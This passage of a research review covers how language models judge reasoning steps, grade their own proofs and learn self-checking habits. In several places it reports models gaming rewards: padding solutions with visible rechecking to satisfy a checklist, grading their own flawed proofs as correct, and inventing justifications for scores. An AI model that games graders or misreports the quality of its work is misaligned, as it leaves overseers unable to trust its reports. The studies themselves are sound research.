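| QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| o1-mini, a reasoning model | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

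The reasoning models could work through a step before judging it. One faulty solution assumed that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). QwQ tested this with θ = 30° and found that the two sides have opposite signs. Process reward models like those in the table judge a step without writing out such a test.

Math-Shepherd's low scores are probably largely due to its labels. To avoid paying experts, its developers had a model continue from each step many times and rated the step by how often the final answer was right. That method fails when the model reaches the right answer despite a wrong step, which is common on hard problems. Good labels still mattered in September 2026, when *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reported that a model trained with additional large-scale step labels had the best overall score in the paper's ProcessBench comparison. A judge trained on automatic pseudo-labels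 did very badly.

Newer benchmarks test step judging on other kinds of material. *LSR-Ben* (2026) covers logic and science, and DeltaBench, from *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, covers the very long chains of thought that reasoning models produce. *GPRM* (2026) includes a test in which the judge must find the earliest critical mistake in the action record of an AI agent, such as one that shops online.

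Current models judge steps much better than models of GPT-4's generation. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested models on 100 artificial reasoning problems, each with 7 to 10 steps. GPT-4o found the first unsupported step in 16% of the problems, and Gemini 3.1 found it in 82.5%. Gemini also classified 94.1% of individual steps correctly. The paper takes the difference between Gemini's two scores as evidence that finding the first unsupported step is a separate skill from classifying individual steps. That may be so, but small error rates in classifying each step add up over a whole problem, which could produce a similar gap.

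### Judging one's own steps while writing them

In a finished solution, a contradiction near the end may expose a mistake near the beginning. A model that judges each step as soon as it has written it doesn't yet have the later steps to check against. It may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake. High scores on judging other models' solutions are therefore only indirect evidence that a model can monitor its own work.

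Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve problems in steps and judge each step. After each step, the model writes a short critique and a score of 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect before continuing. It first learned this format from about 5,000 examples with critiques by GPT-5. At this stage, it marked only 11% of its steps as wrong, when about 20% were.

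Reinforcement learning for correct answers and proper formatting barely changed this. Xu and colleagues then added a reward for critiques. They had no labels for the intermediate steps, so they gave this reward only when the model's last verdict matched whether the final answer was right. They hoped that more accurate judgements of the intermediate steps would lead to a more accurate last verdict.

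| Training | Wrong steps flagged | Right steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 31.1% | 94.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no reward for critiques | 31.6% | 93.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward for critiques | 57.3% | 85.1% |

The reward worked, but it also led the model to reject more correct steps. The trained model flagged 23% of its steps as wrong, when 19% were. Combined with the rates in the table, these figures imply that about half of the flagged steps were right. The model could also still miss simple errors, such as converting 3 megaparsecs to 3,000 parsecs instead of 3 million.

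Writing the critiques did not help the model reach the right answer. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 48.4% with critiques and 48.5% without them, both up from 41.2% before training. The critiques are therefore mainly useful for showing a reader which steps may be wrong. The detection rates are somewhat uncertain because another model, GPT-5-mini, labeled which steps were wrong. In one check, its labels agreed with those of the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 about 88% of the time.

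A model's confidence might indicate which of its steps are wrong even if it writes no critique. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens*, compared signals such as token probabilities with a process reward model's ratings of the same steps. In Qwen2.5-7B, the signals and ratings were clearly related on GSM8K, but the relationship weakened considerably as the problems got harder, which is probably where such signals are most needed. Part of the decline may be due to the process reward model, which also makes more mistakes on hard problems.

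Tests in which researchers plant errors in a model's working are more encouraging. Von Recum and colleagues took correct chains of thought from nine open-weight reasoning models, interrupted them at various points, and inserted a wrong step or a made-up mathematical fact. Each model then continued its own chain eight times. The models usually reached the right answer in most of the eight attempts, though they failed more often when they were small or the interruption came early. But each model had already solved these problems, and another model had written the planted errors. A model probably has more trouble noticing its own mistakes, because they come from something it got wrong itself.

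### Right answers that hide wrong steps

Someone who looks only at final answers will overestimate how often the reasoning is sound. In ProcessBench, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that had the right answer. The figure was 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

Reasoning models can also reach right answers through unsound reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B solve 146 competition problems, and mathematics graduate students checked the working. The models got 80.1% of the answers right, but the reasoning was sound in only 39.7% of all solutions and 49.6% of the 117 with right answers. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models got 13 right answers, none with sound reasoning. The standard was strict, because one unjustified step was enough to fail a solution,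 but olympiad markers also expect full justification.

A solution with a wrong step can still reach the right answer in several ways. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted the flaws in one small model's correctly answered solutions into six types. Sometimes the error doesn't affect the answer, as when a model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks only for the absolute value of x. Sometimes the model tests a few cases and assumes, correctly but without proof, that the pattern always holds. Sometimes an invalid method happens to give the right number, as when cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4.

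The strangest type of flaw is what Mang and colleagues call a miracle step, where the working makes no progress toward the answer and then the correct result appears without any derivation. They suspected that the model already had access to the answer, so they made it answer the same problems with no working and collected its 64 most likely replies. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. This is consistent with the model having memorised some answers in pretraining, but it doesn't prove it, because 64 guesses are a lot and the model could also have found the answer through a partial calculation it did not write down.

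To see whether stronger models have the same problem, the researchers chose 32 questions on which the small model's right answers had all come from flawed reasoning.

| Model | Right answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

The rates are probably lower on ordinary questions, because these questions were chosen to expose this weakness. All four models are from 2025, and the best one produced far fewer flawed solutions than the others.

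Training is probably part of the cause. If a model is rewarded only for its final answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model judge each step in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. The judge marked 18.2% of the steps as wrong in solutions with right answers, and 49.9% as right in solutions with wrong answers. A reward based on the final answer would therefore encourage many bad steps and discourage many good ones.

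One remedy is to grade the working against a checklist written for each problem. When Mang and colleagues did this during training, miracle steps fell by 71%. The share of 2024 AIME problems that the model solved with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

But a model can also learn to earn credit without improving its answers. Xie and colleagues found this when they scored each solution as a whole against a checklist, which led the model to pile up visible checking. On the 2025 AIME, 48.1% of its attempts got stuck rewriting and rechecking the same steps. The researchers cut this to 26.5% by tying each checklist item to a particular step and keeping these scores separate from the reward for the answer. These changes also raised the share of attempts with a right answer and no wrong steps from 34.5% to 46.7%.

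### Models that grade their own proofs

A final number can't serve as the reward for a proof, because the reasoning is the answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to write and grade proofs. Without this training, a model could use outside criticism but did not apply the same standard to its own work. When it wrote a proof and then assessed it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate grader easily found flaws.

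DeepSeek first trained the grader, which it calls a verifier. Mathematicians gave each proof in a set a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound overall but had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The verifier had to list any problems in a proof and predict its score, and it received more reward the closer its prediction was to the mathematicians' score.

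This left a loophole, because the verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0 while inventing the reasons. So the developers trained a second grader to check whether the problems the verifier listed were real and justified its score, and made the verifier's reward depend on this too. The average quality of the verifier's criticism, as rated by the second grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before.

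The proof-writing model then had to finish every proof with a grade and a critique of its own. Its reward, if it followed the required format, was

0.76 × P + 0.24 × (1 − |G − P|) × C

where P is the verifier's score for the proof, G is the grade the model gave itself, and C is the quality of its critique. With C equal to 1, this gives:

| Verifier's score | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
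| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a flaw always earns a higher reward than hiding it, and fixing the flaw earns the highest. This depends on the verifier being right, so the verifier had to improve as the proofs did. For new proofs, DeepSeek ran the verifier many times and had the second grading model check any faults it reported. By the last two rounds of training, this process had replaced human labelling entirely.

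The trained model can also use its grades while solving a problem. For the hardest contests, a program started with 64 proofs per problem and had the model grade each one 64 times. The model then revised the best proofs in response to the criticism, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Human experts judged that the system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90.

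The human marking matters because the proof writer and the verifier were versions of the same network and might miss the same errors. Shao and colleagues report that when the system failed to solve a problem completely, it usually identified the real gaps in its proof. On another set of olympiad problems, the average proof improved substantially as the model got more chances to revise, and the proofs it graded highest were better than average, but the system's own verifier scored that test. The contest results are firmer evidence of the system's ability, but they do not show how much self-grading added, because they also reflect better proof writing and a great deal of computing.

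DeepSeek trained its model to judge steps as part of writing a proof, but a scaffold can make a model alternate between solving and checking without that training. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a scaffold designed to work with different models. Its prompt tells the solver to declare whether its solution is complete or partial and, if partial, to state only what it has rigorously proved. This gives the model an acceptable alternative to bluffing but can't guarantee an honest verdict, so the pipeline still checks the solution separately.

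## Theory on how good a checker has to be

GPT-4's judgements helped it in tree search but mostly hurt it when it reviewed finished answers. How often a checker makes mistakes partly explains the difference. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) used a simple model of solving by trial and error to calculate how many mistakes a checker can make before it does more harm than good.

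### The retry model

A solver needs a certain number of good steps in a row, where a good step is one that leaves the right answer within reach. The solver writes a step and a checker judges it. If the checker accepts the step, the solver moves on. If not, the solver tries that step again, as many times as it takes. One bad step that gets through makes the final answer wrong. Three numbers describe the process:

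- μ is the probability that a newly written step is good.
- e− is the false rejection rate, the share of good steps that the checker rejects.
- e+ is the false acceptance rate, the share of bad steps that the checker accepts.

Both error rates depend on the quality of the step. If 90% of steps are good and the checker rejects a fifth of those, e− is 20%, even though only 18% of all steps are both good and rejected. (The paper's definitions could mean either figure, but its proof needs the 20%.)

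On any attempt, the checker accepts a good step with probability μ(1 − e−) and a bad one with probability (1 − μ)e+. Otherwise the solver is back where it started, so rejected attempts drop out of the calculation. The probability that a kept step is good is therefore

μ(1 − e−) / [μ(1 − e−) + (1 − μ)e+]

Checking helps if this is greater than μ. Dividing both sides by μ and multiplying out gives 1 − e− > μ(1 − e−) + (1 − μ)e+, which simplifies to

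e− + e+ < 1

When e− + e+ is exactly 1, checking makes no difference. For example, a checker that accepts 30% of steps at random has e− = 0.7 and e+ = 0.3. The condition doesn't contain μ, so it is the same for strong and weak solvers, as long as they are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

Checking multiplies the odds that a step is good by (1 − e−) / e+. With μ = 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1. A checker with e− = 0.2 and e+ = 0.1 multiplies them by 8, which makes them 72 to 1. The table shows the effect on a problem with ten steps.

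| Checker | e− | e+ | Kept step is good | All ten steps good | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 90% | 35% | 10 |
| Fairly accurate | 0.2 | 0.1 | 98.6% | 87% | 14 |
| Lenient | 0.2 | 0.4 | 94.7% | 58% | 13 |
| Very strict | 0.9 | 0.05 | 94.7% | 58% | 105 |
| GPT-4's error rates in graph colouring | 0.958 | 0.065 | 85.3% | 20% | 226 |

GPT-4's two error rates in graph colouring add up to 1.023, which makes such a checker slightly worse than a coin toss, and the harm accumulates over ten steps. The lenient and very strict checkers give the same accuracy, but the strict one needs eight times as many attempts. Yu and colleagues conclude that a checker can help without being strong, and that false rejections do more harm than false acceptances when attempts are limited.

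The model also assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. In practice, a solver that has just failed a step is probably facing a hard one. Yu and colleagues allow for this by letting the chance of writing and accepting a good step fall with each retry, to no less than a fraction k of its previous value. Checking is then guaranteed to help if

e− / [k(1 − μ)] + e+ < 1

where e− and μ refer to the first attempt and e+ is the highest rate on any attempt. With μ = 0.9, k = 0.8 and e+ = 0.1, e− has to be below about 7%, whereas the simple model allows anything below 90%. Checking may still help outside this range, but the guarantee no longer applies.

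### Predictions for GPT-4

The formula also works for a whole answer if it is treated as a single step. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* reports the figures needed for GPT-4, which are how often a single attempt was right and how often GPT-4 misjudged an answer. Neither paper applies the formula to these figures, so the predictions below are new calculations.

| | Game of 24 | Blocksworld |
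|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, measured | 5% | 40% |
| Prediction from GPT-4's overall error rates | 29% | 75% |
| Prediction from its error rates on its own answers | about 14% | 63% |
| The same, if it can solve only some of the puzzles | about 11% | 53% |
| Self-critique, measured | 3% | 55% |

The first predictions are far too high, and the limit of 15 attempts explains little of the error. Accounting for it lowers the Game of 24 prediction from 29% to 26% and barely changes the Blocksworld prediction, because GPT-4 would nearly always accept a Blocksworld answer within 15 attempts.

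A bigger problem is that most of the answers used to measure the error rates did not come from GPT-4. In Game of 24, they were mainly correct expressions, correct expressions with one number or operation changed, and random ones. GPT-4 judged 87% of the whole set correctly, but only 71 of the 100 answers it had written itself. The published totals imply that at least 25 of those 29 mistakes were false acceptances. So GPT-4 accepted at least a quarter of its own wrong answers, compared with a tenth of the wrong answers overall. In Blocksworld, it accepted 53 of its 55 right plans but also 17 of its 45 wrong ones. (The paper's tallies for Blocksworld don't fully agree with each other, so these counts are less certain.)

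*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) reports the same leniency in a more controlled test, where only the checker changed. Models judged their own derivations sound about ten times as often as an independent checker did, which was enough to make self-checking do more harm than good.

Retries were also far from independent. If every attempt at a Game of 24 had a 5% chance of success, 15 attempts would include a right answer 54% of the time, but GPT-4's did in only 28% of games. In Blocksworld, 15 independent attempts with a 40% chance each would almost never all fail, but GPT-4's all failed on 32 of 100 problems. GPT-4 must have had almost no chance on some puzzles and a good chance on others. On a puzzle it can't solve, more retries only add opportunities to accept a wrong answer. The fourth row of the table assumes that GPT-4 could solve only the puzzles it solved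 by resampling, and that those were all equally hard for it.

With both corrections, the prediction for Blocksworld is close to the measured score. The prediction for Game of 24 is still too high. Some of the difference could be chance, since there were only 100 games, but misleading critiques are also a likely cause. For example, in a game with the numbers 2, 5, 8 and 11, GPT-4 rejected an answer and wrote that the correct expression was (11 − 2) × 5 + 8, which equals 53 rather than 24.

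On Mystery Blocksworld, a checker that was better than chance still didn't help. GPT-4's error rates there add up to 0.976, so the formula predicts that its score will rise from 4% to 19%. But GPT-4 would accept only about one answer in 170 and had only 15 attempts, and its actual score was 0%.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested the same formula in conditions closer to its assumptions. The solvers received no critiques and answered again until the checker accepted, up to ten times. Across 144 pairings of solver and checker, the predicted gains tracked the actual ones, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

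Models gained least when they checked their own answers and most when a model from a different family checked them. Stronger solvers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suspect that newer models gain little because they already check their work during the first attempt. Phrases like "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. Checking is therefore common, but these figures don't measure whether it works.

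### Why GPT-4's judgements helped tree search

In the search by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4 judged partial solutions to the same hard games, and the success rate reached 74%. One reason is that the candidates were better to begin with. Given GPT-4's overall error rates in this game, its approval multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by about 7.6. If 5% of all candidates are good, 29% of those it approves will be good. But about 40% of first steps in Yao and colleagues' chains still left a way to reach 24, and the same multiplier would raise 40% to 84%. The 84% is only an illustration, because GPT-4's error rates may have been different for partial solutions.

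GPT-4 also judged more carefully in the search, trying out a few combinations before giving a verdict. The self-critique prompt asked only for the value of the expression and a verdict. When Stechly and colleagues told GPT-4 to think step by step before judging, its false acceptances fell to 0.2% and its false rejections to 4.3%. The self-critique score rose from 3% to 32%, close to the 38% that GPT-4 reached when a program pointed out its errors. So most of the failure on this puzzle came from checking without writing out the steps. The improvement took 17 times as many output tokens.

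The same change didn't raise the score on graph colouring. False rejections fell from 96% to 60%, and the formula predicts a score of 41%, but GPT-4 solved none of the problems. Error rates alone cannot explain this gap. In the original tests, GPT-4 often criticised answers by citing lines between points that did not exist, and such feedback could easily spoil the next attempt.

The search could also succeed despite some false rejections because it kept five candidates. It made many more calls, and Stechly and colleagues estimate that searching on one game costs about as much as 150 chains of thought. When they sampled 150 direct answers and had a program pick out any right one, GPT-4 solved 70% of the games. Yao and colleagues had solved only 33% with 100 direct answers from an earlier version of GPT-4. Guessing can thus nearly match the search, but only with a perfect checker at the end,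 whereas the search relied on GPT-4's own judgement to choose which steps to keep.

### Whether checking is easier than solving

Graph colouring illustrates the argument that checking is easier than solving. One problem with 14 points, 17 lines and 3 colours has 3¹⁴, or nearly 4.8 million, possible colourings, but checking a colouring means looking at only 17 lines. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that confirming each link in a chain of deductions is easier than finding a chain that leads from the premises to the conclusion.

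*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any checker can be turned into a solver by proposing candidates and testing them one at a time, so the difference between checking and solving is the computation the search takes. This reasoning assumes the best procedure for each problem, which a language model may not follow. Stechly and colleagues argue that complexity should hardly matter to a model that retrieves something close to what it has seen before. GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct colouring, which supports their argument. But its checks in the Game of 24 were nearly perfect once it wrote out its working, which suggests that it can sometimes carry out a checking procedure.

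Even in principle, checking an answer isn't always easier than finding one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that a solver needs only one right answer, so when many answers are right, finding one may be easier than judging a borderline case. For example, it is easy to draw two networks with different structures by giving one an extra line, but telling whether two given networks have the same structure can be much harder.

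Checking the answer to a factual question may take the same knowledge as answering it. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more in mathematics and logic puzzles than in tests of general or scientific knowledge. However, *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports experiments with invented facts in which models could be better at verifying a fact than at producing it, but only within a certain range of exposure to that fact in training.

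*Hard2Verify* offers more encouraging evidence. Three frontier models judged their own steps on olympiad-level problems, and each agreed with human markers on a larger share of steps than the share it had written correctly. A model that accepted every step would have agreed with the markers only on the correct ones, so each model must have rejected more bad steps than good ones. That makes their verdicts useful, but it doesn't show that judging a step was easier for them than writing it.

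### Experiments on very small models

Yu and colleagues tested their theory on transformers, the type of network behind GPT-4, with only 1, 4 or 16 million parameters. The networks learned multiplication and Sudoku from solutions written by a program. In multiplication, each step removes a digit from one of the numbers and adds its contribution to a running total. In Sudoku, each step fills in some cells. The networks then learned from program-supplied labels to label their own steps as right or wrong. In the results below, they gave one label per step in multiplication and one per cell in Sudoku.

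| Parameters | Task | e− | e+ | Solved without retries | Solved with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Multiplication | 37.6% | 3.8% | 52.7% | 44.6% |
| 4 million | Multiplication | 23.6% | 2.4% | 56.9% | 62.2% |
| 16 million | Multiplication | 13.9% | 1.4% | 65.2% | 76.7% |
| 4 million | Sudoku | 0.2% | 17.3% | 5.2% | 16.9% |
| 16 million | Sudoku | 0.1% | 15.4% | 46.9% | 57.9% |

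These are the harder problems of the kind used in training, such as multiplying numbers of six to eight digits. Retrying helped in four of the five cases. The smallest network got worse. Under the simple model, that can't happen when the error rates add up to only 0.41, as this network's do. Its retries were probably less likely to succeed than its first attempts, and the networks were also limited to 64 steps.

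In another version, a network that had rejected several attempts at a step went back and redid the previous step. According to the theory, going back helps on long problems if the network rejects steps more often after a mistake than when all the earlier steps are correct. A wrong Sudoku grid often breaks a visible rule, whereas a wrong running total in multiplication looks like any other number. Going back raised the 4-million-parameter network's Sudoku score from 16.9% to 45.7%, but it didn't help with multiplication.

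Learning to check could also improve solving. The smallest network scored 52.7% on multiplication without any retries, up from 2.0% before it learned to label steps. The largest network gained nothing. Yu and colleagues trained each network only once, so small differences may be noise.

They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward only for correct final answers. The 4-million-parameter network's multiplication score rose from 62.2% to 77.0%, and its share of good first attempts at a step rose from 78% to 90%. But its checking became much more lenient. False rejections fell from 23.6% to 1.8%, while false acceptances rose from 2.4% to 55.5%. In the formula, that cuts the multiplier on the odds from about 32 to 1.8. False acceptances rose in 20 of the 25 cases where false rejections fell by more than 5 percentage points. Lu and colleagues found a similar shift in much larger Qwen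 models. After reasoning training, these models rejected fewer right answers but accepted more of their own wrong ones.

Yu and colleagues attribute the shift to the limited number of steps in training, which makes false rejections harmful. To test how such errors affect how often the network checks its steps, they made checking optional and replaced the network's verdicts with ones that had fixed error rates. The false acceptance rate was always 10%. When the false rejection rate was also 10%, the network learned to check about 60% of its steps. When the false rejection rate was 40%, the network stopped checking, although by the simple model, checking would still have improved its accuracy with unlimited retries.

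## Training experiments on where checking and subgoal setting come from

Reasoning models check their work and set subgoals without being asked. They might have learned these habits in pretraining, from the worked solutions and arguments in their training text, or only in later training. Where the habits come from matters for the claim about GPT-4, which was not a reasoning model.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

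The best-known case for later training is R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from a base model and gave it mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 solutions, and each solution earned a reward, r, for having the right answer in the right format. The training program then compared each solution with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

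The program adjusts the network to make the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in solutions with a negative advantage less likely. Other terms in the formula keep each change small. If right solutions get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and 4 of the 16 are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one solution is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a right solution has more weight when it is rare. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem.

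After 10,400 rounds of this, with 32 problems in each, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions had grown much longer and more often included rechecking and alternative approaches. Partway through training, one version broke off in the middle of an algebra problem, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation.

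DeepSeek had not trained the model on example solutions before reinforcement learning, so it described reflection as developing during that stage. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already writes at least occasionally. The journal version of the paper, by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, concludes that base models have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that self-verification and reflection "seemed to emerge organically" during reinforcement learning.

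### Reflection in base models

If reinforcement learning only strengthens reflection, base models should already show some. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Shah, Rushton and colleagues, 2025) looked for reflection in 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with versions of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, had been trained on between 38 billion and about 6 trillion tokens.

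The researchers inserted errors into correct solutions. For word problems, another model rewrote the solution as a short program and changed part of it, for example by replacing an addition with a multiplication. It then converted the program back into prose. The checkpoint received the question, the faulty solution and the word "Wait,", and continued the text. Even the earliest checkpoint's output sometimes contained an objection, in one case that 42.6 was not a whole number. Another checkpoint's output included "we forgot the cow!" and a new answer.

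A harder version used the model's own faulty solutions. The table compares the two versions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure rose linearly with the logarithm of the computing used in pretraining, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| | Planted errors | The model's own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of checkpoint and test set with at least one correction | 231 of 240 | 154 of 240 |
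| Correlation of computing with corrected answers (GSM8K) | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Correlation of computing with openly acknowledging an error (GSM8K) | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The first row uses a very lenient standard, since one correction is enough and some test sets had thousands of questions. The paper describes the 154 pairs as 64.2% of "task attempts", which makes self-correction sound far more common than it was. The other rows are more informative, and show that with more pretraining, the models acknowledged their own errors more often but got only slightly better at fixing them. The questions were hard, because the researchers kept only those that every checkpoint of the same size had got wrong.

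"Wait," is also a hint that something is wrong, so Shah and colleagues tried leaving it out. Accuracy on the planted errors still rose with pretraining. They also tried "Wait, I made a mistake", which raised accuracy much more. With "Wait," alone, a model that went on to acknowledge an error did about as well as one told outright that there was a mistake. So the base models could often fix a faulty solution once they recognised the error, but they were less reliable at recognising it.

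A base model rarely reflects without intervention. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, found that the small base model Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected in about 0.6% of its answers to MATH problems. In their example, the model reconsiders a step in a problem about a number sequence but still answers 2, when the correct answer is 504.

Zhu and colleagues then had the base model continue text written by a distilled model, one trained to imitate the output of a reasoning model (here, DeepSeek-R1). They cut the text off just before the distilled model wrote "wait", and the base model then reflected 18.6% of the time. Some of that increase is probably imitation, since pretraining teaches a model to continue text in the style it is given. Still, the base model could reflect in a suitable context, though it almost never did so on its own.

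### Four habits and the Countdown puzzle

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied why some base models gain more from reinforcement learning than others. They used Countdown, the number puzzle from the search experiments, with games such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. One solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They looked for four habits:

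- Verification is checking a result, such as noticing that 30 + 4 = 34 is too high.
- Backtracking is dropping an approach that isn't working, such as adding to 30.
- Subgoal setting is choosing an intermediate target, such as making 8 first.
- Backward chaining is working back from the goal: 32 is 8 × 4, so the other three numbers must make 8.

Verification is a kind of step evaluation, and subgoal setting is a kind of decomposition.

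Two base models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, began with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%. Qwen had shown all four habits more often than Llama before training. But the models differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone cannot show that the habits caused the gap.

The researchers therefore gave Llama the habits before reinforcement learning, a stage they call priming. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that showed chosen habits, trained Llama briefly on these solutions, and then applied the same reinforcement learning.

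| What Llama was primed with | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 30% |
| Empty working, or filler of the same length as real working | About 30–35% |
| Solutions that show the habits | As good as Qwen, or better |
| Solutions that show the habits but end in wrong answers | Same as with right answers |

The filler result rules out that Llama just needed room to write more. The last row suggests that Llama learned a way of working from the examples, since it could not have learned the answers. Reinforcement learning could then reward the attempts where that way of working succeeded.

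Priming had used solutions to the same game, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried changing Llama's general training text. Backtracking and verification were uncommon even in web pages about mathematics. The researchers selected pages that contained these habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with worked answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After reinforcement learning, Llama did about as well as Qwen. A control version, trained on rewritten pages with little sign of the habits, improved much less. At least in these small models, the habits could come from ordinary text, and reinforcement learning built on them.

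When Llama had already learned all four habits, reinforcement learning increased verification and backtracking but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. This may be because Countdown rewards trial and error more than careful division of the problem. Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful habits to differ between tasks. They also saw Qwen write comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" early in training. Later it tried one combination after another without comment until one worked, a kind of checking that counting reflective phrases would miss.

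### Steering a model's internal activity

A base model might also contain some of the mechanisms for a habit without ever showing it in its text. Researchers can look for these with steering vectors. While a network processes a token, each layer holds a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) averaged these lists over the places where a distilled model was backtracking, then subtracted the average over its text in general. If each list had only two numbers and the averages were (5, 2) and (3, 2), the difference would be (2, 0).

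That difference is the steering vector. It points in the direction the network's activity tends to shift when the model backtracks. Adding the vector to the activity while the model was writing made the model backtrack more, and subtracting it made the model backtrack less.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared the base model Llama 3.1 8B with a distilled version. They ran the same reasoning texts through both and made a vector from each model's activity roughly 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking began. Both vectors made the distilled model backtrack, about equally well, but neither made the base model do so. So the base model's activity already contained a signal that the later training seems to have connected to backtracking.

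The vector did more than make the word "wait" more likely. But it was only part of the mechanism, because the signal was often present without backtracking and sometimes absent when the model backtracked. Ward and colleagues tested only one pair of models, and the distilled one had learned by imitation, so the experiment does not show that reinforcement learning produces the same connection.

Zhu and colleagues got a different result with Qwen2.5, where a steering vector could increase reflection in the base model too. They derived the vector from activity at the token immediately before "wait", so it may have acted more directly on the choice of that word.

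### Hybrids of a base model and a reasoning model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, measured how much of a reasoning model's advantage over its base model they could reproduce by steering the base model. They sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's working into 5 to 15 kinds by the model's internal activity, then trained a steering vector for each kind in the base model.

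The base model then solved problems with the reasoning model running alongside it. When both models predicted the same next token, the hybrid used that token. When their predictions differed, the hybrid used the reasoning model's activity to identify which kind of sentence was needed, added the matching vector to the base model's activity, and used the token the base model then predicted.

The table shows results on MATH problems for three reasoning models built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The last column is the share of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model that the hybrid closed.

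| Reasoning model | Later training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three benchmarks, hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for the four models trained only by reinforcement learning and about 11% for the four distilled models. For the first group, the scaffold steered only 5% to 12% of tokens. When the researchers replaced the vectors with random ones of the same size, the hybrids did worse than the base model alone.

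Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while imitation teaches new ones. The two groups differ greatly, but the paper acknowledges that the low figure for distilled models could also mean that the method was bad at capturing what they had learned. And for the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed only about half of the gap on the two sets of competition problems.

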